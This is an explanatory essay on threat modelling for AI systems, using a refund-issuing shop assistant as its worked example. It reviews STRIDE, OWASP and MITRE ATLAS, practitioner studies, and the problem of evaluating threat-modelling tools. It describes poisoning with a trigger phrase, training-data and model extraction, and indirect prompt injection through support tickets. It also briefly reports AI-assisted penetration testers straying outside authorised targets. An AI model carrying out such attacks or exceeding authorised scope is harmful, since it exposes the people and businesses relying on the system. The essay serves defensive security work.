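# Threat modelling for AI-based systems: why people still do it and how to evaluate the tools that help them

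## What threat modelling is and what AI adds to it

Threat modelling means using a description of a system to work out what an adversary could do to it, then deciding what to do about those threats. Engineers usually do it on a design, before the code is written or while it is changing, because a weakness costs less to fix in a design than in a running product. The practice developed for ordinary software, and practitioners have since applied it to cars, buildings and, more recently, systems built around machine learning.

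Threat modelling uses four terms that people blur in everyday speech. A *threat* is something an adversary could do to a system that would cause harm, such as getting a refund from an online shop for a purchase they never made. A *vulnerability* is a particular flaw that makes this possible, such as a refund service that never checks whether the order number belongs to the person asking. *Risk* is the size of the threat, usually calculated as likelihood times harm. If the shop expects fifty such refunds a year at £80 each, the risk is £4,000 a year. A *threat model* is the written result, which describes the system, its threats and usually the countermeasures. The threat exists as soon as the shop decides to give refunds online, but the vulnerability exists only if somebody leaves out the check. Fixing that vulnerability doesn't remove the threat, because several vulnerabilities can allow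 the same fraud and others may remain.

### Four questions and a refund assistant

Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who once led the design of a Microsoft threat-modelling tool, worked out between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. To see how the questions apply, suppose the shop sells kitchen appliances and has a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model, reads company documents and can issue refunds.

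Teams usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram (DFD), which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties, the data flowing between them and the trust boundaries. Engineers were drawing DFDs in the 1970s, well before anyone used them for security. Shostack warns against mistaking the diagram for threat modelling itself. A whiteboard sketch is enough if it answers the question.

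The three outside parties in the shop's diagram are the customer, the supplier that hosts the language model, and the payment provider. The shop runs two processes, the chat application and the refund service. The three data stores are an index of company documents (the returns policy, product manuals and old support tickets), the order database, and a collection of past support conversations that the shop used to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further for this job. When a customer sends a message, the chat application searches the index and sends the model the message, the passages it found, and the shop's standing instructions (the *system prompt*). The model returns either text for the customer or a request for a refund. The application passes any refund request to the refund service, which looks up the order and instructs the payment provider to pay. Trust boundaries run between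 customer and shop, between shop and model supplier, and around the refund service and order database, where money is at stake.

To answer "What can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a six-part checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a way of breaking one security property. An analyst checks an element of the diagram against each letter in turn, as shown here for the refund service.

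| STRIDE category | Property at stake | Threat to the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Another program on the shop's network poses as the chat application and requests refunds |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the amount or the bank account on its way to the payment provider |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having received a refund, and the logs cannot settle it |
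| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Error messages reveal order details to anyone who guesses an order number |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops honest customers from getting refunds |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer obtains a refund so large that only a supervisor may approve it |

None of this needs a language model. The shop would have the same six entries if a clerk with a web form replaced the assistant. Shostack has written a book on STRIDE, but he thinks people who have never heard of it should be able to answer the question. He kept the phrasing broad so that they would spend less time arguing over what counts as a threat.

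A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" with any of four risk management options: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. To deal with the oversized refund, the shop could make the refund service refuse anything above £50 without a supervisor's approval, remove the refund function from the assistant, insure against the loss, or accept it. The £50 limit would still let small fraudulent refunds through. The risk of those losses is *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the chosen countermeasures are in place. Shostack also counts a decision to leave something out as a result. His example is a company that stops collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up because it notices that it must protect them and never uses them.

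Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found some threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* sets the standard as a "good enough" job. Shostack later widened the question to include whether the work was effective and efficient, whether people would do it again, and whether penetration tests find fewer or less serious problems over the years. A team could pass all of these checks and still have missed a serious threat.

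### What the AI parts add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, runs an online guide to AI security called the AI Exchange. Its opening page, *AI Security Overview*, describes AI security as an extension of ordinary security, in which the old threats remain and new assets (things worth protecting) bring threats of their own. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works about attacks and defences, takes the same view of systems that contain language models. The shop's new assets are the training data, the model, the prompts, the retrieved documents and the permission to use the refund service.

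In *data poisoning*, someone who can write to the store of past conversations used for training could add a few hundred in which the clerk grants a refund whenever the customer uses a certain phrase, and the fine-tuned model may learn to do the same. Another threat is *extraction of training data*. Models memorise some of what they train on, and Moia and colleagues list personal information and access keys among the things that can resurface in answers, so a patient customer might obtain another customer's address. The best time to prevent this is before training, when the shop can still remove the addresses.

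An attacker can also attack the model itself by querying it until they have built a working copy. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, staff who play the attacker, did this to an internal model that allocated cloud resources. Without touching the code, the team looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, then used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

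Prompts and retrieved documents share a weakness that has little precedent in the shop's older software. A well-built database query keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. OWASP notes that a document or a tool's output can steer a model even where engineers meant it only as data. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that the model follows as an instruction. In the direct form, a customer types that the returns policy no longer applies. In the indirect form, a customer opens a support ticket containing a sentence addressed to the assistant. A clerk closes the ticket, the ticket is added to the index, and weeks later the chat application retrieves it while answering someone else. The DFD places the index inside the shop's boundary, although people outside the shop wrote part of its contents.

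The assistant's permissions determine what the injected sentence can achieve. If the assistant could only write, a successful injection would end in a bad answer. A system whose model can also act is called an *agent*, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop this makes possible. Hostile text alters the agent's reasoning, the resulting decision changes stored memory or calls a tool, the tool changes something outside, and the agent reads the changed state back in. OWASP's overview lists three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data. The attacker's text must reach the model during the session of someone with access to the data, the model or a connected agent must be able to read that data, and one of them must be able to send it to the attacker. As drawn, the shop's assistant can send text only to the customer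 in the chat, the model supplier and the refund service. With an email tool, it would probably meet all three conditions.

This changes the answer to the third question. OWASP advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed whatever filters they install, and to enforce limits in the surrounding software. The £50 ceiling therefore belongs in the refund service rather than in the system prompt, where an attacker could try to make the model ignore it.

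AI also makes the first question somewhat harder to answer. Shostack wants each team to model the part it is working on now, because changes there take little work and someone is available to make them. But the ticket attack starts in a system that another team probably owns, and OWASP adds that an agent with many tools can combine them in more ways than anyone can list at design time. The shop's assistant has only one tool, so it is still manageable. For larger agents, a diagram will leave out some of what the system can do, and OWASP also asks for monitoring and limits at run time.

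STRIDE can label these threats once they are known. Poisoning is tampering, extraction is information disclosure, and an injection that ends in an unauthorised refund is elevation of privilege. The checklist is less certain to help anyone find them, because an engineer who asks about tampering at the document index will think of a break-in before a customer filing a ticket. STRIDE-AI, which Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published in 2021, is meant to help with this by starting from the assets of machine learning. The analyst lists the assets, asks how each could fail (a step borrowed from reliability engineering), and matches each failure to a STRIDE category by the security property it breaks. For the shop's past conversations, one failure would be "contains examples that no clerk wrote". That is a form of tampering, and it leads the analyst to poisoning even if they don't know the term.

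### The catalogues in 2026

The other way to find AI threats is to look them up in a *threat catalogue*, a published list of known threats or attack techniques. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is the catalogue closest to attackers' behaviour. It arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the adversary wants at that stage) and technique (how they get it), and includes case studies. ATLAS is growing fast: MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release, while CyberDefenders, a security-training company, counts about 101 and 57 in the May 2026 release. Unless MITRE merged or dropped entries, a tool built on the older release lacks about a third of the techniques in the newer one. According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, MITRE now releases new versions monthly,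 and users can filter techniques by maturity, a grade for the strength of the evidence that they have been used. Anyone who reports a tool's score against ATLAS should state which release they used.

OWASP's AI Exchange is broader, with more than 300 pages on threats and countermeasures for all types of AI, and its editors revise it continuously. A sister OWASP project publishes two shorter lists meant to raise awareness. One of them, the 2026 Top 10 for language-model applications, came out in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. OWASP (2026) says it tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree.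 Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat.

The first entry in OWASP's December 2025 list for agents is Agent Goal Hijack (OWASP, 2025). The AI Exchange, under the same foundation, treats goal hijacking as an impact, and prompt injection and related routes as the threat. Tools built on these two sources could therefore report the shop's ticket attack under different names.

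Public bodies have published two more catalogues. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mapped assets and threats across the life cycle of an AI system in December 2020. The map is still useful for training data and models, but it predates assistants that issue refunds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

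A catalogue may list an attack that nobody has tried on a system like the shop's. Baek and colleagues looked at 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents. Each study had released code, prompts or data. Most of the evidence concerned prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, usually with a single agent. The studies they selected provided less evidence on long-running attacks and attacks on groups of agents.

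### Three kinds of tool

A *threat-modelling tool* is software that helps people draw the system, suggests threats or countermeasures, or estimates risk. Tools that suggest threats do so in three ways.

Some tools apply rules to a diagram. In Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, the user draws a DFD and the program lists STRIDE threats based on the diagram's elements and flows. Others, such as the research prototype ThreatFinderAI, look threats up in a catalogue. PLOT4AI, which OECD's *PLOT4AI* describes as a library of more than 100 AI threats, comes with an assessment tool for applying them to a project. The newest tools, such as Auspex, use a language model to write the threats from a description of the system. Companies are already trying language models at scale. In *Appsec roundup*, Shostack (2026) points to an account by Amazon and the travel group TUI of threat modelling for more than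 100 teams on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running such models.

These approaches can overlap, since a language model can read a catalogue before it writes, but the difference affects how a reviewer can check the output. Rules and catalogues return only what somebody put into them, so a reviewer can open them and see that, for instance, nothing covers poisoned support tickets. A language model has no such list to inspect, and it may return different threats for the same description the next time.

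## Why people remain central to threat modelling

Somebody therefore has to decide which of a tool's suggestions to believe. That is part of what people mean when they call threat modelling "human-centred", but the phrase covers three claims: that people do most of the work, that much of its value lies in what the participants learn and agree on, and that tools cannot yet do it well enough. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. A company might work by hand out of habit when a tool would do better, and people could use a perfect tool and still know nothing about their own system. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) uses the phrase differently, to mean the study of threats to people rather than to systems.

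### How teams do it

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes everyday practice, based on ten interviews with 13 people between August 2022 and February 2023. They came from seven organisations, each with thousands of employees, in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. A typical session includes the developers, an architect, the product owner (who decides what the team builds next) and a facilitator from the security team. The group draws the system, usually as a DFD, and discusses it, using STRIDE as a loose guide. They stop when they have covered every element or nobody has anything new to add, and the facilitator writes the report.

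Most of the organisations had tried or considered threat modelling tools, but they generally used only simple drawing tools in the sessions themselves. Interviewees complained that Microsoft's tool needs a lot of detail before it produces anything useful, down to the version of the encryption protocol on a connection, and that teams without security expertise cannot interpret its output. One interviewee had considered automatically opening a ticket for each suggested threat, but imagined ending up with ten thousand open tickets.

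People also have to settle the scope, which they find hard. A team that starts too early has no firm design to analyse, but if it waits too long, the system is too big for one session and some decisions can no longer be reversed. Architectural documents are almost never up to date, so participants spend the first part of the meeting working out what they have built. Some interviewees resented the lost time, though they also saw the chance to correct the documents as a benefit.

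Threat modelling tends to be less thorough outside large organisations. In *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers and found that almost all worked ad hoc. Some kept an attacker's point of view in the back of their minds while coding, some relied on a remembered list of threats, and others applied standard protections without asking what they were for. Many were volunteers with little time, and few had security training. More than half did no threat modelling for at least one of their projects. Kaur and colleagues had screened out developers who never think about threats, so practice among open-source developers in general is presumably worse.

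Experts also depart from textbook methods. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, watched 12 medical-device security experts look for threats to two invented devices, drawn from a set that included an insulin pump and a surgical robot. The experts jumped between threats, countermeasures and dangers to the patient rather than working down a list. They also traced how a clinician or patient would use the device, step by step, and considered the different ways customers might install it. Much of this came from personal experience. Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021), in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, interviewed 11 experts on systems such as vehicles and industrial plant, who relied mostly on checklists and reviews by colleagues to judge the quality of a threat model.

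Together, these studies are strong evidence that people were doing most of the threat modelling at the time. But the Dutch and medical-device interviews had both ended by July 2023, before most teams had access to a capable language model. If a survey in late 2026 found that tools produce most new threat models and that teams use them with little change, it would refute the claim that people still do most of the work. The Amazon and TUI project, which involved more than 100 teams, suggests that such a result is now plausible. The current reliance on people is also not much of an argument for keeping it, because in open-source software it often means that hardly anyone does threat modelling.

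### What the participants get out of it

The best-known statement of the claim about value is the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which 15 practitioners, including Shostack, published in 2020. It values people and collaboration over processes, methodologies and tools, and "a journey of understanding" over a snapshot of the system's security. According to its principles, dialogue creates common understanding, documents record that understanding and make measurement possible, and results are meaningful only when they are of value to stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. The manifesto still recommends a useful toolkit, and it warns against leaving the work to a "hero" with a supposed gift for it. It is based on the practitioners' experience of practising and teaching threat modelling, not on experiments.

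The Dutch interviewees largely agreed. They threat-modelled to find threats, but many also valued it because developers learned to think about what could go wrong and gained a practical way to discuss security within the team. One used threat models to explain security to people outside IT. Several thought the process mattered more than the quality of the document it produced. This is also why they preferred persuading teams to forcing them. In their experience, teams that threat-model only because a policy requires it lose interest and tick boxes, and one interviewee expected such teams to stop writing problems down.

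Follow-up is the weak point of this account. In most of the organisations, nobody systematically checked whether the team had dealt with the threats it found. Follow-up depended on the team and on the product owner's priorities, and one product owner didn't find the results exciting enough. One interviewee called the effectiveness of threat modelling "an article of faith". The interviews cannot show whether participants still learned something that improved their next design, or whether the sessions changed less than their organisers believed.

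Verreydt and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts. Most interviewees were advocates of threat modelling and were often the only person interviewed from their organisation. None came from an organisation that had tried threat modelling and given it up. All 13 held dedicated security roles, so the main evidence that developers learn from these sessions comes from the security staff who run or promote them.

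Other studies look at results but don't isolate the effect of learning. Thompson and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, Stevens and others taught a threat-modelling method to staff at New York City Cyber Command and followed them over time. They linked concrete security improvements to the method, and the staff became more confident about explaining security needs to others. In the other, Fulton and others had 14 student teams design and build a hub for internet-connected devices, and the teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. In both studies, a good document might have produced the same result regardless of who wrote it.

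To test whether people learn something important by taking part in threat modelling, a researcher could give half of a set of similar teams a finished threat model from a tool and have the other half produce their own. Some months later, the researcher would compare what the teams knew, what they had fixed and how well they designed the next feature. If the teams that only received a document did as well as the others, that would be evidence against the claim.

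### People who threat-model AI systems

There is much less evidence about practitioners who threat-model AI systems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It examines a small firm whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The software's data-flow diagram has ten processes, three of them assisted by a language model, and 27 data flows. The researchers, rather than the firm's developers, applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI systems. They then checked which categories of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications they had identified with each method.

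One category didn't apply to the system. Of the other nine, ThreatFinderAI and a method called ADMIn each covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, and excessive consumption of computing resources. The remaining method, built for AI sold as a cloud service, covered three and missed prompt injection. None of the methods covered supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency. For the shop, excessive agency concerns whether the assistant should be able to issue refunds at all. A team that relied on any of these methods would have had to think of that unaided.

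Seven of the firm's developers then read a report of the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question, and all three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting the model too much. The sample was tiny, and the developers never used the methods themselves. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. This counts slightly against the claim that people learn by taking part, because these developers seem to have learned a good deal from a document. However, they had followed the analysis as it went along, and nobody tested what they remembered later.

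Other interview studies cover related work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews and *Organization Matters* (2025) on 17, mostly with people who probe models for harmful behaviour rather than analyse system design. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders did not know how to secure a machine-learning system. If that still holds, people are central to threat modelling for AI partly by default, and many of them are not well prepared for it.

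### What the refund assistant's diagram leaves out

People have to supply facts that the shop's DFD doesn't contain and make choices on the shop's behalf to get from the diagram to a decision. The table adds some plausible details to the example.

| Step | What the diagram does not show | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the system | Clerks close tickets without removing the customer's text, and another team runs the index | Knowledge of daily work |
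| Decide whether a suggested threat is real | The payment provider sends refunds only to the card that paid, so changing the bank account achieves nothing | Knowledge of existing controls |
| Decide whom to trust | An agency supplies extra clerks at Christmas, and they can write to the store of past conversations | Knowledge of people and contracts |
| Rank the threats | The owners fear one leaked address more than £4,000 a year in fraud | Knowledge of what the business cares about |
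| Choose countermeasures | Most of the shop's appliances cost more than £50 | Knowledge of the trade, and authority to spend staff time |
| Accept the residual risk | Who will answer for the losses | Authority |

Neither the DFD nor STRIDE includes the shop's prices, which would prompt someone to question the £50 limit. This shop sells kitchen appliances, so many of its refunds could exceed that amount. Suppose it makes 400 refunds a week and 250 of them are over £50. If a supervisor spends three minutes on each of those, the checks take 12.5 hours a week. At £20 an hour, that costs £13,000 a year, more than three times the £4,000 of fraud the shop expected. A limit of £200 might be better, or an automatic check that the order belongs to the person asking for the refund, with a supervisor handling unusual cases.

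The Dutch interviewees had the same difficulty. They said estimating risk takes both security expertise and knowledge of the business. One thought the teams would still be guessing even with a proper framework, and another found it hard to represent business logic in existing tools.

Most of the table concerns knowledge, which somebody could write down and give to a tool, but knowledge doesn't confer authority. An engineer who knows everything about the refund service may still have no right to accept a £4,000 loss for the company, and the same would be true of a model that estimated the loss to the penny.

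### How close the tools are

Of the reasons to rely on people, the claim that tools cannot do the work well enough is the most likely to go out of date. Researchers who benchmarked tools against experts' threat models found that the tools fell short, but there is little evidence either way about current language models. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (November 2026) reviews 21 studies of language models across the software life cycle, of which only three concern threat modelling and planning. Those three studies favour structured prompts and specially adapted models over plain prompting, but their results come from a few specific settings.

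In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that language models write so confidently and at such tedious length that readers tend to believe the output and are too bored to check it. Checking also takes some skill in threat modelling, which the people who most need a tool tend to lack. He accepts that a model might still improve security where the alternative is untrained people or no threat modelling at all, and Kaur's interviews suggest that this is often the case. Shostack is on the advisory board of IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software. ThreatModeler, another vendor, similarly concludes in *From Prompt to Proof* (2026) that AI makes threat modelling easier to start but not easier to trust. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its report recommends governed platforms over plain prompting.

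Much of the missing context may also be easier to get now. The blog post *threat modeling with llms* is by the builder of a tool that asks people about their system before it suggests threats. The builder now thinks a coding agent could in principle answer those questions by reading the code and tracing the data flows. At the shop, such an agent could discover that tickets enter the index unedited, and perhaps that refunds go only to the original card, but it could not learn about the Christmas agency from the code.

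The best recent measurement comes from penetration testing, in which authorised testers attack a running system to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 testers into 20 pairs matched by experience and gave each person eight hours on an identical network. One member of each pair could use a coding agent and the other had no language model. Those with the agent made 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without. The researchers also ran the agent alone once, and it made 22 findings but never got past the outermost part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers got further, as did three of the 20 unassisted ones.

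Threat modelling has no running system on which to prove a finding, so these figures don't carry over directly. The claim that tools fall short at threat modelling would no longer hold if reviewers who didn't know the source rated a tool's threat models as highly as experts' models. The test would need to use systems from several organisations, none of which the tool's developers had seen. AI models improved so fast up to late 2026 that it would be unwise to base the case for keeping people central on the expectation that no tool will pass such a test.

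### The argument over full automation

Supporters of automation point to a shortage of experts. *Big Cybersecurity Bet #4*, by the security team at the file-sharing company Box, describes STRIDE reviews that take weeks, depend on a handful of overworked architects and finish when the code is already live. The Dutch security teams also could not support all their development teams, and some were still working through a backlog of systems already in use. A tool such as Auspex, which its makers say produces a threat model in minutes, therefore does not have to be as good as an expert to be useful. A shop that would otherwise wait three weeks for a review, or never get one, benefits from a list that includes the ticket attack even if half of the other entries are useless, as long as somebody can identify the useless ones.

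Better models could remove many of the reasons for keeping people in the work. They could miss fewer threats and invent fewer false ones. An agent that reads the code doesn't need a person to type in protocol versions, and it can redraw the diagram whenever the code changes, which none of the Dutch organisations had managed to automate. Shorter and more specific output would be easier to check. One Dutch interviewee thought that teams could do everything themselves after seeing it done once, apart from a "last 5%" that only security experts notice. A good enough model might notice that part too.

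Unwritten knowledge is harder for a model to obtain. It cannot look up the agency clerks if no document mentions them, but it can generate questions, such as who has access to past conversations. Answering five good questions takes far less time than attending a workshop. People would still have to supply the answers and notice when they changed.

Whether people need to learn from the exercise depends on what they will do afterwards. Box argues that the readers of security guidance are no longer human, because coding agents now write entire codebases. If an agent both receives the advice and makes the fix, a developer's awareness of prompt injection matters less than it did in 2022. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, argues that people's understanding of their own systems matters more as models write more code. Dandy works for Shostack's consultancy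 and the article promotes his new book, but the argument has some merit for the shop. A manager there will eventually want to give the assistant an email tool, which would probably meet the last condition for stealing data. A manager who has talked through the ticket attack with the engineers may see the problem sooner than one who was sent a 40-page file and may not have opened it.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 95% of whom had used language models for it in the previous year. When asked to suppose that a system was technically capable of doing the whole job alone, 85% still wanted people involved. Those 142 respondents could each give up to two reasons. The most common was controlling risk and safety boundaries (65.5%), followed by checking results (53.5%), making decisions about the attack and understanding the environment (40.8%), and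 managing complex environments (27.5%).

These are the opinions of people recruited through security communities and by word of mouth, many of whom earn their living from the work in question. Their reasons also suggest that some didn't fully accept the premise that the system had all the necessary technical ability. Such a system would presumably understand its environment, yet two in five gave that understanding as a reason to keep people. The leading reason applies only partly to threat modelling, which, unlike a penetration test, cannot take down a live service. A person's presence also doesn't guarantee control. In the experiment, 15 of the 20 testers assisted by an AI model went outside the authorised targets, compared with two of the 20 who worked without one.

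Of the reasons people remain central, responsibility for accepting a risk seems the least likely to disappear as models improve, though software can do some of the work even here. The shop's directors could let a tool accept any risk it estimates at under £500 a year and send the rest to the finance manager. Most entries might then never reach a person. The directors would still have chosen the £500 limit, and they would have to explain themselves if the tool estimated the ticket attack at £300 and the attack cost the shop £30,000.

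## Why there is no perfect threat model to test against

Nobody has a complete list of the threats to a system, so a threat-modelling tool can't be tested by counting how many of them it finds. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when they evaluated ThreatFinderAI in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. They wrote that "perfect" threat models to test against are lacking, and that threat modelling still depends heavily on people. So they asked whether users could apply the tool sensibly in practical settings, whether the resulting threat models were relevant, and whether the tool supported meaningful discussion of risk. They also compared users' work with a baseline threat model written by four experts, which they said they could not prove exhaustive or correct.

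Those are reasonable goals, but a tool could meet all of them and still leave out the threat that ruins the company. A better test would compare the tool's output with a perfect reference, which would list every valid threat to the system and nothing else, worded so clearly that anyone could tell whether the tool had listed each one. Ten experts could not produce that in a month, and probably not in a year, so lack of effort is not the only obstacle.

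### Why experts cannot simply write one

A STRIDE analysis has a finite number of checks, but each check can turn up any number of threats. In the common element-by-element version, the analyst checks each outside party against two of the six categories, each process against all six, and each data store or data flow against three. If the shop's diagram has ten data flows, that makes 57 checks in total, which a team could finish in a day or two. But the single check for tampering with the document index covers an instruction in the customer's support ticket, a hidden sentence in a supplier's manual, an employee quietly rewriting the returns policy, and other methods that attackers will think of.

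Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, accept that the number of valid threats has no theoretical upper limit. When they scored tools, they therefore didn't count a threat as false merely because it matched none of the system's known flaws. As a result, padding the list of threats doesn't lower a tool's score.

People can also write the same threat at several levels of detail. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, contrast a traditional tool's entry, "User can be spoofed", with a language model's, in which the attacker gets past facial recognition with a high-quality photograph or video of the user. An expert's list for the shop might have one entry, "customers obtain refunds they are not owed", where a tool lists three: a typed injection, an injection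 through a ticket and a guessed order number. The tool's precision on those entries is 100% if an evaluator counts three matches, but 33% if the evaluator counts one match and two surplus entries. More careful drafting wouldn't remove the problem, because different levels of detail suit different purposes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "Perfect Representation" among its anti-patterns for a similar reason: no single view of a system is ideal, and additional ones may reveal different problems.

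Vague entries can change a score even more. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues had two teams at a truck manufacturer analyse the same system, a phone app that updates the software in a truck's control units. One team wrote "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The other team's entry for the same threat described what data an attacker would collect and what that data would give access to. The researchers accepted 12 of the vaguer team's 27 entries and rejected 15, mostly because the entries gave too little information to judge. In the 2019 version of the study, the researchers left those 15 out of the score, so the team's precision was 100%. In the later version they counted them as wrong, which lowered it to 44%.

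People can disagree even about which category a threat belongs to. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) compares language models' STRIDE labels with those of 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. One attack involves sending a false identifier for part of the network. 3GPP classified it as elevation of privilege, while the models tended to label it spoofing. Both labels are defensible, since attackers often gain privileges by pretending to be something else.

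Whether a threat is valid depends on what the analyst assumes about the system and the attacker. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 96 threat models of one online service that delivers invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of them and experts wrote five. The models came with 640 written assumptions, which were most often used to rule out threats (58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts'). One assumption was that a certain channel was unencrypted, which made tampering possible. Another was that encrypted data flows made a process immune to tampering. Only about 9% of the assumptions were about the attacker. Anyone who uses one of these models as a reference without its assumptions cannot tell whether its author missed a threat or ruled it out.

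Assumptions matter even when researchers deliberately write false threats. For *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) wrote ten threats for each of two systems, half of them bogus, to test how well people could tell the real ones from the bogus ones. In one bogus threat, an attacker who hasn't logged in submits code to a GitHub repository. They explain that this cannot happen once the owner has set branch protection rules. Such an attacker would probably fail anyway, but the stated reason doesn't apply to a repository without those rules.

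Many assumptions are guesses because the system doesn't exist yet. When the shop draws its diagram, nobody can check whether the refund service compares the order number with the customer, because nobody has written that code. By the time they can check, the design has probably changed and the reference is out of date. A successful attack later proves that a list left something out, but a year without one doesn't prove any listed threat wrong, since attackers may not have tried.

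More experts would help, but they wouldn't all write the same list. The two teams at the truck manufacturer had comparable expertise and found 12 and 13 correct threats, of which they shared only six. At a second company, teams with little security background found 40 and 32 and shared 14. If an evaluator used the truck manufacturer's 13-threat list as the reference and scored the other team's 12 correct threats against it, that team would get 46% recall and 50% precision. Part of the gap arose because the teams used different variants of STRIDE, and in one variant analysts skip less important parts of the system. Some of it was disagreement, as when one team wrote "Repudiation is not a problem" where the other had found a threat.

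Results also vary widely between teams that use the same method. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams using one of the variants found an average of 3.57 correct threats an hour, with a standard deviation of 3.17.

Combining experts' opinions gives a more consistent result, but it can still be incomplete if the experts all have the same blind spot. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) reports that 39 security experts varied a good deal in their individual rankings but gave a more consistent answer when the researchers combined them. *ThreatForest* (2026), about a tool that generates attack trees (diagrams of the steps in an attack), acknowledges that when language models from two families check the output, a blind spot common to both can survive. Human experts, who may have blind spots of their own,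 therefore make the final check.

There is also no agreed point at which a threat model is finished. The Dutch teams stopped when they had covered every element or run out of ideas. At the truck manufacturer, the team that went through the diagram element by element finished about an hour early, having found four high-priority threats, while the other team found the same four and four more.

### What AI systems make worse

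Few people know both security and machine learning. Only one of the four experts who wrote the baseline for ThreatFinderAI specialised in AI security, and all four had to compile threats by hand from industry reports and research papers. A panel with only conventional training would probably do worse. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) warns that people who apply ordinary security practices to software that contains a language model are likely to overlook, mishandle or ignore the threats specific to it. If the people who write a reference list don't know that a support ticket can carry instructions to the language model, an evaluator who trusts their list will mark a tool down for including that attack.

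Checklists don't yet make up for the shortage. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) proposes a counterpart to STRIDE for language models because he thinks there are many answers on how to threat-model them but few great ones. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) identifies shortcomings in LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, when analysts apply it to generative AI. It adds that a different way of searching for threats might have revealed different shortcomings.

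Catalogues of attacks, which an evaluator might use instead of a panel of experts, also have gaps. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, has no exact counterpart for some of the steps that *ThreatForest* generates, such as the use of a misconfigured trust policy in a cloud account. Catalogues of AI attacks such as ATLAS also grow so fast that a reference based on one release can soon be incomplete.

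Records of real attacks would be a useful check on the experts, but few exist for AI, and OWASP's incident counts didn't support its experts' top ranking for prompt injection. Von der Assen and colleagues also lacked data on AI risks, so they could not prove that the financial loss estimates in their case study were correct.

### What an incomplete reference does to the scores

Evaluators still calculate precision and recall, but threats missing from the reference list distort both. Suppose experts list 20 threats to the shop's assistant and a tool lists 30, of which 12 match. The tool's precision is 12/30, or 40%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. More than half of its list appears to waste the reader's time, and the tool appears to miss two threats in five.

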